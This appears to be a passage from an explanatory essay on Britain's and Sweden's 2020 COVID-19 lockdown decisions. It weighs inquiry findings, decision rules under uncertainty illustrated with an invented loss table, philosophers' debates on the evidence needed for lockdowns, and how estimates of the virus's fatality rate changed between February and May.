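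That day Boris Johnson asked everyone to stop non-essential contact and travel. On the 18th SAGE advised that the evidence now supported closing schools, and the head of the NHS in England described plans to discharge an estimated 16,000 people from hospital, postpone surgery and retrain anaesthetists. Other extracts published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that by the 21st ministers were hearing of 872 new cases in a single day. Johnson announced the lockdown on the 23rd, and it took legal force on the 26th. Ministers had waited only a week after the advice of the 16th, too short a time for its effect to show in hospital figures.

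### Should advisers recommend a policy?

In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch uses this episode to examine what scientific advisers should do. He distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which describes the likely consequences of each option, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one. For example, an adviser gives light advice by estimating how much closing schools would lower peak demand for beds. Recommending that schools close is heavy advice, because it also requires a judgement about how much lost schooling a given reduction in deaths is worth.

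SAGE's minutes contain several examples of the second kind. The minutes of 13 March record that "the science suggests" household isolation should begin soon, but that recommendation follows from the science only if one already has a goal. The 18 March advice on schools has the same form. Ministers gave such statements a lot of weight. One secretary of state told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he would follow scientific advice "in very large part", though it was not always clear cut.

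Birch objects that heavy advice makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible, because ministers can say they followed the science while scientists can say ministers decided. He still thinks advisers may recommend a policy in a grave emergency. He believes SAGE's main mistake in early 2020 was to rely too much on one set of reasonable worst-case assumptions, and he considers its use of heavy advice a lesser problem.

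The inquiry later found ministers partly at fault. According to Hallett, they never gave SAGE clearly stated objectives, and the slogan "following the science" gave the false impression that SAGE's advice alone determined policy. Advising is difficult without objectives, because advisers have to guess which consequences ministers care about. Report 9 has a similar gap. It set aside the economic and ethical questions but still concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, which follows only if overwhelmed hospitals are unacceptable whatever the consequences of preventing them. Most ministers probably accepted that premise, but the paper could not establish it.

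### The inquiry's verdict

Hallett rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. By the middle of the month they had clear advice that the epidemic would kill an unacceptable number of people without a lockdown, and she thinks no government with a duty to preserve life could have ignored it. "They had no choice by then," she writes. But she holds them responsible for ending up in that position, because they had wasted February, their testing and tracing system was inadequate, and they had not introduced milder restrictions while cases were few.

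She claims that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary, and that if the lockdown had come a week sooner, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July. An UnHerd article (2025) calls it absurd that she says she does not advocate lockdowns and then regrets that Britain did not have one earlier. The two positions are compatible, since someone can prefer to avoid an operation and still think that a patient who needs one should not wait. But there is some tension between them, because one advantage she sees in earlier advice is that the government would have had time to find out whether it worked, and a lockdown on 16 March would have left no time for that.

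The same article objects that the inquiry ignored cost-benefit studies of lockdown. Hallett acknowledges severe harm to schooling, mental health and the economy, and criticises the governments for not examining it properly beforehand. But if they had no choice, it is hard to see how examining it more closely could have changed the decision. She bases her conclusion on a duty to prevent deaths on that scale, which leaves open whether that duty justifies a lockdown however much harm it causes.

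### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The estimate comes from Ferguson's team at Imperial, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the actual one on the 23rd, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A 2021 paper by the Imperial researchers Edward Knock, Lilith Whittles and colleagues gives the same difference. They fitted an epidemic model to regional data from England, including deaths, and estimated how R had changed as each measure came in. When they reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have avoided anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

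The size of the effect is unsurprising, because total deaths are roughly proportional to the size of the epidemic on the day a lockdown starts, if infections fall at the same speed whenever it begins. A reduction of 48% therefore means that the epidemic nearly doubled during the week of delay. This is slower than growth in early March, so the model seems to include some effect from the advice of 16 March.

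Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a letter to the head of Britain's statistics regulator, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that its summary was too definitive in saying that modelling had "established" the figure. But he pointed out that the full report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and that Hallett used the model to illustrate a conclusion she had drawn from the evidence as a whole.

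A more substantial objection is that infections may have stopped rising before the lockdown. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April. Fatal infections take a little over three weeks on average to end in death, so the infections behind that peak probably happened around 16 to 18 March, before the lockdown. If so, advice and private caution had already stopped the growth, and the model wrongly attributes their effect to the legal order. This weakens the case for a compulsory lockdown more than the case for acting earlier. If advice was enough to stop the growth in mid-March, the same advice a week earlier, when infections were doubling every three days, might have saved even more lives than the inquiry's figure suggests.

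## Rules for choosing when the danger is unknown

A government must choose a policy even when it doesn't know how deadly a virus is, and waiting is one of the choices. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, only some of which require estimates of probability.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where nobody can put any probability on an outcome, from bounded uncertainty, where people know, for example, that the probability is between 10% and 20%. A government facing bounded uncertainty can often still choose a policy, because the same one may be best throughout the range.

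### An invented choice

Suppose a government has three options in mid-March, and the virus will turn out to be either severe or mild. The losses below are invented and combine deaths, illness, lost income and lost liberty in a single arbitrary unit.

| Option | Loss if severe | Loss if mild |
|---|---|---|
| Lock down six weeks, then review | 15 | 7 |
| Wait six weeks, then review | 30 | 4 |
| Commit to full suppression | 15 | 15 |

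A mild epidemic causes a loss of 4 if the government leaves it alone, and six weeks of needless lockdown add 3. A severe epidemic causes a loss of 15 if suppression starts at once, but 30 if it starts six weeks late, after many more people have died. If the government commits to full suppression, the loss is 15 either way, because suppression continues even if the virus is mild. The example assumes that six weeks are long enough to find out whether the virus is mild or severe.

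To apply the expected value rule, the government multiplies each loss by its probability, adds the results and chooses the option with the smallest total. If p is the probability that the virus is severe, the expected losses are:

- lock down and review: 15p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 8p
- wait and review: 30p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 26p
- commit: 15

Locking down with a review beats waiting when p, the probability that the virus is severe, is above 1/6, or about 17%. Compared with waiting, it adds 3 to the loss if the virus is mild and prevents a loss of 15 if it is severe. Commitment beats waiting only when p is above 11/26, or about 42%. It never beats lockdown with a review, because the two lead to the same loss if the virus is severe and commitment adds 8 more if it is mild.

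Nobody could have defended an exact value of p in March, but the government only needed to know whether it was above 1/6. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. Scott Alexander's figures of 10 or 20% for February fall on either side of 1/6, so on these figures the choice was close at that time. By the middle of March, after the news from Lombardy, a probability below 1/6 was hard to justify.

The losses were uncertain too. Sunstein points out that break-even analysis fails when costs and benefits could both be anything from zero to enormous. A government might then treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which gives expected losses of 11 for lockdown with a review, 17 for waiting and 15 for commitment. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, because having no reason to think one possibility more likely than another is not a reason to think they are equally likely. The answer also depends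 on how the government divides up the possibilities. Adding "very severe" to a list of "mild" and "severe" would raise the chance of a virus that is at least severe from a half to two thirds, without any new evidence.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Here the worst losses are 15 for lockdown with a review, 30 for waiting and 15 for commitment. Of the two options that include a review, lockdown is therefore better than waiting under maximin. Commitment ties with lockdown with a review, but a government has no reason to choose commitment, because its loss is the same in one case and larger in the other.

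A rule that considers only the worst case can lead to strange choices. Suppose waiting causes a loss of only 16 if the virus is severe and none if it is mild. Maximin still favours the lockdown, because the lockdown's worst-case loss is 15, even though its expected loss is smaller only if the virus is more than 87% likely to be severe.

On the day Britain locked down, Legal Planet's *Uncertainty in the Age of Coronavirus* (2020) described a compromise rule called α-maximin, which weighs the best and worst case of each option according to how pessimistic the chooser is. In the post's invented example, lockdown beats waiting once the worst case gets more than a sixth of the weight, so even a fairly optimistic government would lock down. The post also advised governments to stay flexible rather than commit to a strategy early.

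The minimax regret rule uses every entry in the table of losses. Regret is the difference between the loss a government suffers and the smallest loss it could have had, given how the virus turned out. Under this rule, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock down six weeks, then review | 0 | 3 | 3 |
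| Wait six weeks, then review | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Commit to full suppression | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Lockdown with a review is again the best choice, though the government may still regret it. If the virus is mild, the lockdown will have wasted 3, and critics will be able to prove it. *Even if 2020 hindsight reveals the lockdown wasn't right*, a blog post from April 2020, argues that if officials in March faced a credible risk of millions of deaths, they were right to lock down even if the virus later proved mild, just as someone whose house never burns down was still right to insure it. The logic is sound, but the post assumes that no lockdown could do as much harm as a bad outbreak, which many critics dispute.

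### When should the worst case decide?

Sunstein calls maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. In *Maximin* (2020) he nevertheless lists four conditions under which it is attractive:

- the worst case is very bad and not improbable;
- the worst case is very improbable, but so bad that it dominates the expected value;
- very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones;
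- nobody can assign probabilities at all.

An ordinary expected value calculation may already support the same precautions as maximin under either of the first two conditions, so maximin adds something only under the others.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein also discusses the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when three conditions are all met. The chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the safe minimum, and would find the worst outcome of the other options almost impossible to accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise policy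 could be based on any disaster someone can imagine.

The threat in March 2020 was realistic, and Heather Hallett's view that the British governments had no choice is close to Rawls's point about unacceptable outcomes. Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum fits less well, because lockdown took away work, schooling and the company of family, which people cared about a great deal. The loss might be comparable to Gardiner's $50 over a few weeks, but not over a year.

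In *Averting Catastrophe*, which covers COVID-19 and climate change, Sunstein says that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is catastrophic. He still warns against using it where precautions are very costly or create uncertain dangers of their own, a warning that clearly applies to lockdowns.

### Fat tails and ruin

Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb, who study complex systems and extreme risks, went much further than Sunstein. On 26 January 2020, three days after the Wuhan lockdown began, they argued in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens* that governments must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such an outbreak.

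One of their two main reasons was that pandemics are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. Human height is not fat-tailed, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average, but the influenza of 1918 killed tens of thousands of times as many people as SARS. The average of past outbreaks is therefore a poor guide, because the next one could exceed all of them combined.

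The other reason is that repeated risks of ruin add up. A gambler who keeps making bets that could bankrupt him will eventually go bankrupt, however good the odds on each bet. If every new pathogen had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and of surviving five hundred, under 1%. Norman and colleagues conclude that a society must never accept such a risk, even if it would probably survive this time.

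They also thought early estimates were too low. A few superspreaders cause many of the infections, so a small early sample will often miss them and understate R0. Deaths lag behind infections, which makes early fatality rates too low as well. They recommended reducing travel and contact early, especially because little was known about the virus.

The claims about ruin are hard to apply to this virus, because nothing known in January suggested that it could end humanity. Norman and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, saying that failure to act will mean losing everything, "if not from this event, then one in the future". But that makes their advice a policy for all new outbreaks, so they should count the cost of restricting travel for each one that fades. Their list of biases is also one-sided, because it includes the delay in deaths but leaves out undiagnosed mild cases, which have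 the opposite effect.

Their practical advice is easier to defend. In January, a government could restrict travel at a small fraction of the cost of a national lockdown, and an expected value calculation might well have supported doing so. Their case for early limits on movement is much less useful for deciding what to do in March, when the virus was already spreading within Europe.

### The precautionary principle in Sweden

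The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a grave threat before anyone has proved it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motivation is a history of early warnings that people disregarded until avoidable damage had occurred. The COVID-19 warnings that people disregarded in February 2020 clearly belong to that history.

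The Swedish ethicist Anders Nordgren explains the usual distinction between weak and strong versions of the principle in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* (2023). Officials may act despite incomplete evidence under a weak version and must act under a strong one. In the invented example, the weak version would allow the government to lock down but give it no reason to prefer that to waiting. The strong version would rule out doing nothing but leave open whether to impose a lockdown or something milder.

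In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein describes an even stronger version of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The principle was developed mainly for chemicals and new technologies, where it is clear who creates the risk. In a pandemic, everyone who goes to work or to a party creates some risk, so under this version a shopkeeper would have to prove that it was safe to open.

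Sweden's Corona Commission, the official inquiry into the country's response, recommended a strong version of the precautionary principle. Nordgren quotes it as saying that "it is better to act than to wait for better data for decision ...". The Commission found that Sweden had done too little, too late, partly because officials waited for evidence. Swedish law on communicable diseases requires measures to rest on "science and proven experience", which are lacking when a virus is new.

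Yet the Commission was not convinced that Sweden should have locked down. On Nordgren's reading, it wanted testing and contact tracing of people returning from skiing holidays in northern Italy, a temporary ban on entry, and temporary closures of places such as restaurants and shopping centres. It gave three reasons for doubting extended or repeated lockdowns: many countries that used them had much worse outcomes than Sweden, the lockdowns restricted freedom unjustifiably, and people would not tolerate them for long. The comparison of outcomes is weak evidence because countries with bad epidemics had more reason to lock down.

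Other governments had cited precaution as a reason for lockdowns, so the same principle supported opposite policies. Nordgren thinks officials can solve this problem by treating the principle as a general direction and then specifying how serious and urgent a threat must be, which measures to take and for how long, who decides, and when to revise the decision. He also wants the response to be proportionate to the threat, but admits that this is hard to judge when both the threat and the effects of the measures are uncertain.

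Once officials have settled these details, the details determine the policy, and the precautionary principle adds little except that lack of proof doesn't justify doing nothing. That advice would have been useful in Stockholm and London in February 2020, but it doesn't help much in choosing between closing restaurants and ordering everyone to stay at home.

### Precaution against the lockdown

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that every option carries risks, including doing nothing. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that trying to take precautions against all these risks would rule out every option.

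The philosophers Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu applied precautionary reasoning to COVID-19 in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, published in May 2020. On the assumptions behind the Imperial College model, precaution favours a lockdown. If the infection fatality rate is much lower and distancing less effective, precaution favours protecting people from a devastating recession. They cite estimates that the recession after the 2008 financial crisis led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. They expected the 2020 recession to be worse. However, private caution would have caused part of the 2020 recession's damage even without a lockdown order.

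The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a similar complaint in *Covid Heterodoxy in Three Layers* (2020), saying that policymakers paired the most pessimistic scenarios for the virus with rather rosy ones for lockdowns. He thinks a lockdown of a few weeks doesn't have a significant worst case, but one lasting months does, because it can bankrupt businesses, permanently set back poorer children's education and, at the extreme, lead to a breakdown of social order. He suspects that officials concentrated on the disasters that voters would soon blame them for.

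The invented example can include such a danger. Suppose a lockdown might set off a depression that adds 20 to the loss. The worst case for lockdown with a review then rises from 15 to 35, which is worse than the 30 for waiting, so waiting becomes the maximin choice. But a government that waits and finds the virus severe will probably have to lock down later, perhaps for longer. It would then face the same danger of a depression, the worst case for waiting would rise to 50, and the early lockdown would again be the maximin choice. The answer depends on whether waiting avoids a lockdown or only postpones it. Sweden avoided one, while Britain tried milder measures first and then locked down.

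### What a review is worth

Lockdown with a review does well in the original example because the government can change its mind. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here it equals the expected loss from commitment, 15, minus the expected loss from lockdown with a review, 7 + 8p, where p is the chance that the virus is severe. The difference, 8(1 − p), is 4 when that chance is 50%, 0.8 when it is 90%, and zero when the government is certain that the virus is severe.

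If the government learns that the virus is mild, it no longer needs the option either, because it has no reason to keep the lockdown. In both cases the argument for buying time no longer applies, and the government can compare the future costs and benefits of each measure, leaving aside losses already incurred. This is the theoretical case for being cautious in March and weighing costs in May. In practice the change would be more gradual, because a government may learn how deadly the virus is without yet knowing about immunity, the effect of school closures or the date of a vaccine.

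Lucie White, Philippe van Basshuysen and Mathias Frisch use a similar argument to defend the first lockdowns in *When is Lockdown Justified?* (2021). They point out that a government can lift a lockdown if its harms prove too great, whereas even a couple of weeks' delay can have irreversible results. But some of a lockdown's harms are also irreversible. A bankrupt restaurant doesn't reopen when the order ends, and a patient who missed cancer treatment may die of it. In the example, the needless lockdown wastes 3 and the needless delay wastes 15, and the argument depends on that difference in size.

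The case for a temporary lockdown also depends on ministers actually reviewing it. If they never do, the lockdown becomes a commitment, and the probability needed to justify it rises from 17% to 42%. If q is the chance that they review it and act on the result, lockdown beats waiting when p exceeds (11 − 8q)/(26 − 8q), which is about 32% when q is 50%. Ministers have some reason to avoid a review, because lifting a lockdown early may look like admitting it was a mistake.

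A review is also useless if nobody has learned anything. If the government still can't tell after six weeks whether the virus is mild, it has to either lift the lockdown without knowing the danger or extend it and add to the loss. If the virus is mild, two extensions at 3 units per six weeks raise the loss from 7 to 13, almost as much as full commitment. Governments therefore need to do research during a lockdown. Blood surveys can measure how many people have been infected, even while everyone is at home. Measuring the lockdown's effect is harder, because that requires a comparison with a place that didn't lock down.

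In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), the economist Charles Manski criticised forecasts that conveyed more certainty than the evidence allowed, and suggested "adaptive diversification". A government can try different policies in different places, as an investor spreads money across several companies, then compare the results and shift towards the policies that work.

In the invented example, diversification would reduce the largest possible regret. If five sixths of the country locks down and one sixth waits, the regret is a sixth of 15, or 2.5, if the virus is severe. If it is mild, the regret is five sixths of 3, also 2.5. Both are below 3, the largest regret from locking down everywhere. But this calculation treats the regions as separate, and an infectious disease would spread from the region that waited. Diversification may work better between countries with closed borders,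 or for measures such as school reopening dates, than for a lockdown in half of England.

### Did governments know enough?

The philosophers Jason Brennan, Chris Surprenant and Eric Winsberg think it is a mistake even to treat a lockdown as one option among others, as the rules so far have done. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, dated 20 May 2020, they argue that leaders failed in their epistemic duties, meaning their duties to find out enough before acting.

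One argument against the lockdowns is that a liberal state treats freedom as the default, so it must justify any restriction, and heavier restrictions require better evidence. Lockdowns are among the heaviest restrictions a state can impose, yet on this view the data and models of spring 2020 fell below any plausible standard. Proponents compare this with imprisoning someone. A court may not convict a defendant on poor evidence, even though releasing a murderer is also dangerous.

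That comparison explains why they would reject the threshold of 1/6. No court would imprison someone on an 18% chance that he was guilty, even if the expected harm from releasing him were greater. In a summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, they accept that a pure utilitarian, who counts only good and bad consequences, would have found it just as hard to justify staying open as closing. They claim only that governments had not met their burden of justification, not that staying open was the right policy.

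Van Basshuysen and White replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021), mostly on the facts:

- **Fatality rate.** The critics cited an early WHO figure of 3.4% as an example of bad data. That was a CFR, and the Imperial College model used a much lower IFR instead.
- **Hospital demand.** The critics said that the model had greatly exaggerated the need for intensive care. Van Basshuysen and White picked the scenario closest to what Britain did, which gave a peak of about 4,000 beds. England alone had about 3,900 in use at the peak in April.
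- **The modellers' record.** The critics wrote that Neil Ferguson's group had predicted 136,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease. The figure was the top of a range that began at 63.
- **Evidence that lockdowns work.** The critics found no peer-reviewed study showing this for any epidemic. At least two had appeared by early May 2020.
- **Harm from lockdowns.** The critics suggested that deaths from layoffs might already rival those from the virus. Their source was an article on LinkedIn whose worst scenario had 47 million Americans out of work. The actual peak was about 23 million.

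Most of these corrections are convincing, and together they seriously weaken the claim that the models were wildly pessimistic. The match on hospital beds is less impressive than it looks, because van Basshuysen and White chose the scenario after the event, and a more optimistic one in the same report gave a peak of only 1,600. Still, Britain's restrictions were stricter than those in their scenario, so the model does not seem to have exaggerated.

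Studies published in May aren't evidence of what leaders knew in March. White and colleagues provide better evidence, noting that on 25 February SAGE already had indications from Wuhan, Hong Kong and Singapore that such measures could reduce R to about 1. This gave some support for a national lockdown, though not much.

Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* (2021) that van Basshuysen and White had misconstrued their claims. Van Basshuysen and White responded in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021) that they had set out to prove only that the case against lockdowns rested on false claims, not that lockdowns were justified. So neither side claims to have shown whether locking down was the right policy.

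### Lower standards in an emergency

The more important disagreement is about the standard of evidence. Van Basshuysen and White suggest that an emergency may change this standard, because requiring strong evidence first would make urgent action impossible. They later developed this view with Frisch, arguing that a state may restrict liberty on uncertain evidence if people's ordinary behaviour poses an unacceptable risk to others and the danger is urgent.

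For the first condition, White and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, by which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes, because most people gain from being allowed to drive. They argue that going out in a pandemic does not, although everyone exposes everyone else, because the old and the ill bear much more of the risk and get less of the benefit, since they have to stay at home anyway. If hospitals overflow, everyone also loses access to care.

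They argue that, because the decision was urgent, the comparison with prison supports the first lockdown. Police may hold a suspect for 24 hours before charging him, on evidence that would not support a conviction. They liken the first lockdown to those 24 hours and say a long one would need evidence closer to the standard for a conviction. They cite John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist who became a leading critic of prolonged lockdowns but thought the initial one was justified "given what little we knew about this new virus".

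A government could call anything an emergency, so it needs some evidence that the danger is urgent. That evidence was also uncertain in March, but ministers could be surer that hospitals would overflow than of how many people would die. The emergency argument is therefore fairly strong for a lockdown meant to protect hospitals, and weaker for one meant to avoid a particular number of deaths.

White and colleagues limit their defence to affluent countries that could reduce the harm with loans and benefits, and where a lockdown was unlikely to cause a health disaster of its own, so it does not obviously cover India.

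### Whom should a minister believe?

Levy and Savulescu approach the same problem from a non-epidemiologist's position. They think non-experts should defer to the consensus on vaccines or climate change, because many researchers with different methods and biases have tested it over many years. No such consensus on COVID-19 existed in the spring of 2020. Even if most epidemiologists had agreed, there hadn't been time to rule out that they were following one another.

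They consider three things a minister might do when experts disagree, and find problems with each. He could try to settle the dispute himself, but he lacks the knowledge. He could look for the more trustworthy expert, but Ferguson and Ioannidis both had outstanding credentials. Or he could choose a policy between the two proposals, which can be worse than either. When one doctor recommends antibiotics and another recommends none, half a dose may be the worst choice. Similarly, a half-lockdown that leaves R above 1 might do much of the harm of a full lockdown without stopping the epidemic.

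Levy and Savulescu tentatively answer that governments should follow their established advisory bodies, provided they chose the members well. They call this the least bad option and accept that it could lead different countries to different policies. On this view, Britain and Sweden might both have acted responsibly, since each listened to its own experts. The standard is modest, since a government could meet it and still make a terrible decision. It also doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether to count lives or years of life, on which Levy and Savulescu think epidemiologists have no special authority.

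Levy and Savulescu also warn that governments may act for the wrong reasons, preferring a dramatic measure to a less visible one that works better. Similarly, goalkeepers usually dive left or right for a penalty, even though there is some evidence that they would save more by staying in the middle. A keeper who dives and misses has at least made a visible effort. Levy and Savulescu are still reluctant to blame governments for locking down, given the pressure and the lack of any reliable consensus. They say decision-makers could not wait for the information, because much of it would come from the results of their decisions.

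### A burden that grows with time

By the end of April, some people who had accepted the first lockdowns thought governments needed new reasons to continue them. The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser made this case in *The burden of proof is on those who impose burdens*, published on 30 April 2020. He had defended the initial lockdown and did not claim to know that it was time to end it. But he argued that its defenders had to show why it should continue, and that this became harder each week.

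Feser compares the state to a surgeon, who must convince the patient that an operation is necessary. The patient doesn't have to prove that it isn't, even though the surgeon is the expert. Feser thinks that forbidding people to earn a living, like cutting someone open, is normally a serious wrong, so the state needs more than a possibility that the virus will surge again to justify it. He adds that paying people not to work doesn't remove this burden of proof, because he considers making them dependent on the state a further harm that needs its own justification.

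The case for a lockdown does not necessarily weaken with time, even though the harm accumulates as savings run out and children miss more school. If surveys had shown in April that the virus was far deadlier than anyone thought, governments would have had stronger grounds for the second month of lockdown than for the first. Ignorance does become a weaker excuse over time, because a government is partly to blame if it still doesn't know in week ten what it could have measured in week three.

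Feser thought the burden had grown mainly because hospitals were no longer in danger of being overwhelmed. That reason did not depend on the virus proving less deadly. A government that locked down to protect its hospitals could reopen once they had enough free beds and it had a way to keep infections from surging again, even if its estimate of the fatality rate had not changed since March.

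## How the estimate of the danger changed between March and May 2020

A month before Italy's national lockdown, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 1% of people who caught the new virus would die. Most later studies, which had far more data, put the figure for Europe and North America between 0.5% and a little over 1%. In the months between, the public heard figures as high as 3.4% and as low as 0.01%.

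### How 18% became 1%

In *Severity of 2019-novel coronavirus (nCoV)*, a report of 10 February 2020, Dorigatti, Okell and colleagues estimated a fatality rate of 18% for patients diagnosed in Hubei, the province around Wuhan; between 1.2% and 5.6% for travellers diagnosed outside mainland China; and about 1% for everyone infected, with a range of 0.5% to 4%.

The Hubei figure came from comparing 45 deaths reported on 1 February with 3,156 new cases reported on 5 February, a ratio of 1.4%. But deaths were doubling every five days and patients took about three weeks to die, so the people dying had fallen ill when there were less than a tenth as many new cases a day. Correcting for this raised the ratio to 18%. This 18% was a CFR for patients ill enough for Hubei's hospitals to test them. To estimate the IFR, the team needed test results from people who were tested whether or not they felt ill.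 Japan and Germany had flown citizens out of Wuhan and tested them, so the share who tested positive gave a rough idea of how many people in the city had the virus.

The best-known figure of the spring was much cruder. According to KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus announced on 3 March that about 3.4% of reported cases had died, higher than previous estimates of about 2%. He added that seasonal flu kills far fewer than 1% of those infected. He was comparing COVID-19's case fatality rate with flu's infection fatality rate, which made the gap look larger than it was. A WHO spokeswoman quoted by Hot Air (2020) called the 3.4% "crudely calculated" and expected it to change.

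Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, found that the estimated risk of death varied widely by place. Using data up to 5 March, they put it at 4.2% for a group of 82 countries and territories, 0.8% for China outside Hubei and 0.6% for a cruise ship. They suspected that the lower figures were closest to the truth, but advised readers to consider a range of 0.25% to 3%.

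### A cruise ship and six evacuation flights

In early February, Japan quarantined the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with 3,711 people on board, at Yokohama. Officials tested most of them and so found many infections that doctors elsewhere would have missed. By 20 February, 619 people had tested positive, about half of them without symptoms. Seven had died by early March.

Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, allowed for patients who might still die and estimated an IFR of 1.3% on board (95% confidence interval 0.38% to 3.6%). The average age on the ship was 58, so they adjusted the figure for age. At the death rates Chinese doctors had recorded for each age group, about 15 (5%) of the 301 passengers and crew with symptoms would have died. Russell and colleagues estimated 2.6% for this group,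 which suggested that the Chinese rates were about double the true rates. Halving the overall Chinese CFR of 2.3% gave about 1.2%, and halving it again to include people without symptoms gave an IFR of 0.6%.

An Imperial team reached almost the same figure by a different route. Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, started with 1,023 deaths among 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases in China, a crude CFR of 2.29%. Then they made three corrections:

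1. They allowed for patients who had not yet died and added cases that doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test. This raised the CFR to 3.67%.
2. They assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus. The shortage of young patients in the records then meant that doctors had missed many mild cases. Adding them lowered the CFR to 1.38%.
3. They used tests on six evacuation flights from Wuhan to estimate how many people had the virus at all. This gave an IFR of 0.66%, with a range of 0.39% to 1.33%.

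The last correction depended on just six people, the passengers who tested positive out of 689 (0.87%). If the 689 were typical of Wuhan's 11 million residents, about 96,000 people in the city had a detectable infection at the end of January. But with so few positives, the true share could have been between 0.32% and 1.9%. Verity and colleagues also checked their age-specific rates against the *Diamond Princess*. At those rates, 2.8% of the people infected on board would have died by 25 March, but only 1.4% had, or ten out of 712. They suggest that testing of the flight passengers may have missed some mild infections or that the ship's passengers received unusually good care.

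Ferguson and colleagues calculated the 0.9% IFR they used for Britain in Report 9 from Verity and colleagues' estimates for each age group. They adjusted those estimates to allow for some ages being more likely to catch the virus, then applied them to the British population. The average IFR depends heavily on the ages of the population. Verity and colleagues put the IFR at 0.145% for people under 60 and 3.28% for those 60 and over. At those rates, if everyone is equally likely to catch the virus, the average is about 0.46% in a country where 10% of people are 60 or over and about 1.1% where 30% are.

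### Ioannidis and Lipsitch, 17 and 18 March

The day after Report 9 came out, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) published *A fiasco in the making?* in STAT, a medical news site. He called the pandemic a possible "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". He considered WHO's 3.4% fatality rate meaningless because no country had tested a random sample of its population, so nobody knew whether officials were missing infections by a factor of three or 300.

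He also adjusted the death rate on the *Diamond Princess* to the ages of the American population, which gave 0.125%. After adding other sources of error, he thought anything from 0.05% to 1% was reasonable. If the rate was at the lower end, he wrote, locking down the world might be "totally irrational", and he compared it to an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat. Russell and colleagues used the same seven deaths on the ship to estimate a rate of 0.6% for China. Their figure was higher partly because they allowed for deaths still to come and adjusted to the ages of China's diagnosed patients, who were probably older than the general population.

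Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied on STAT the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (2020). He agreed that the fatality rate and the number of infections were both unknown. But the number of severe cases is the product of the two, and doctors in Wuhan and Italy could see how large that number became when the virus spread freely.

Suppose a city of 400,000 people has 1,000 patients in intensive care. This could mean that 20,000 people have caught the virus and 5% of them became critically ill, or that 200,000 have caught it and only 0.5% did. In the first case the epidemic has barely begun, but in the second it will soon begin to shrink because half the city has already caught the virus. Lipsitch ruled out the second case by arguing that no well-tested country could be anywhere near half infected. He concluded that cases would grow again when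 governments relaxed their measures.

Blood surveys later supported Lipsitch on this point. In Spain, one of the worst-hit countries in Europe, only about 5% of people had antibodies by early May.

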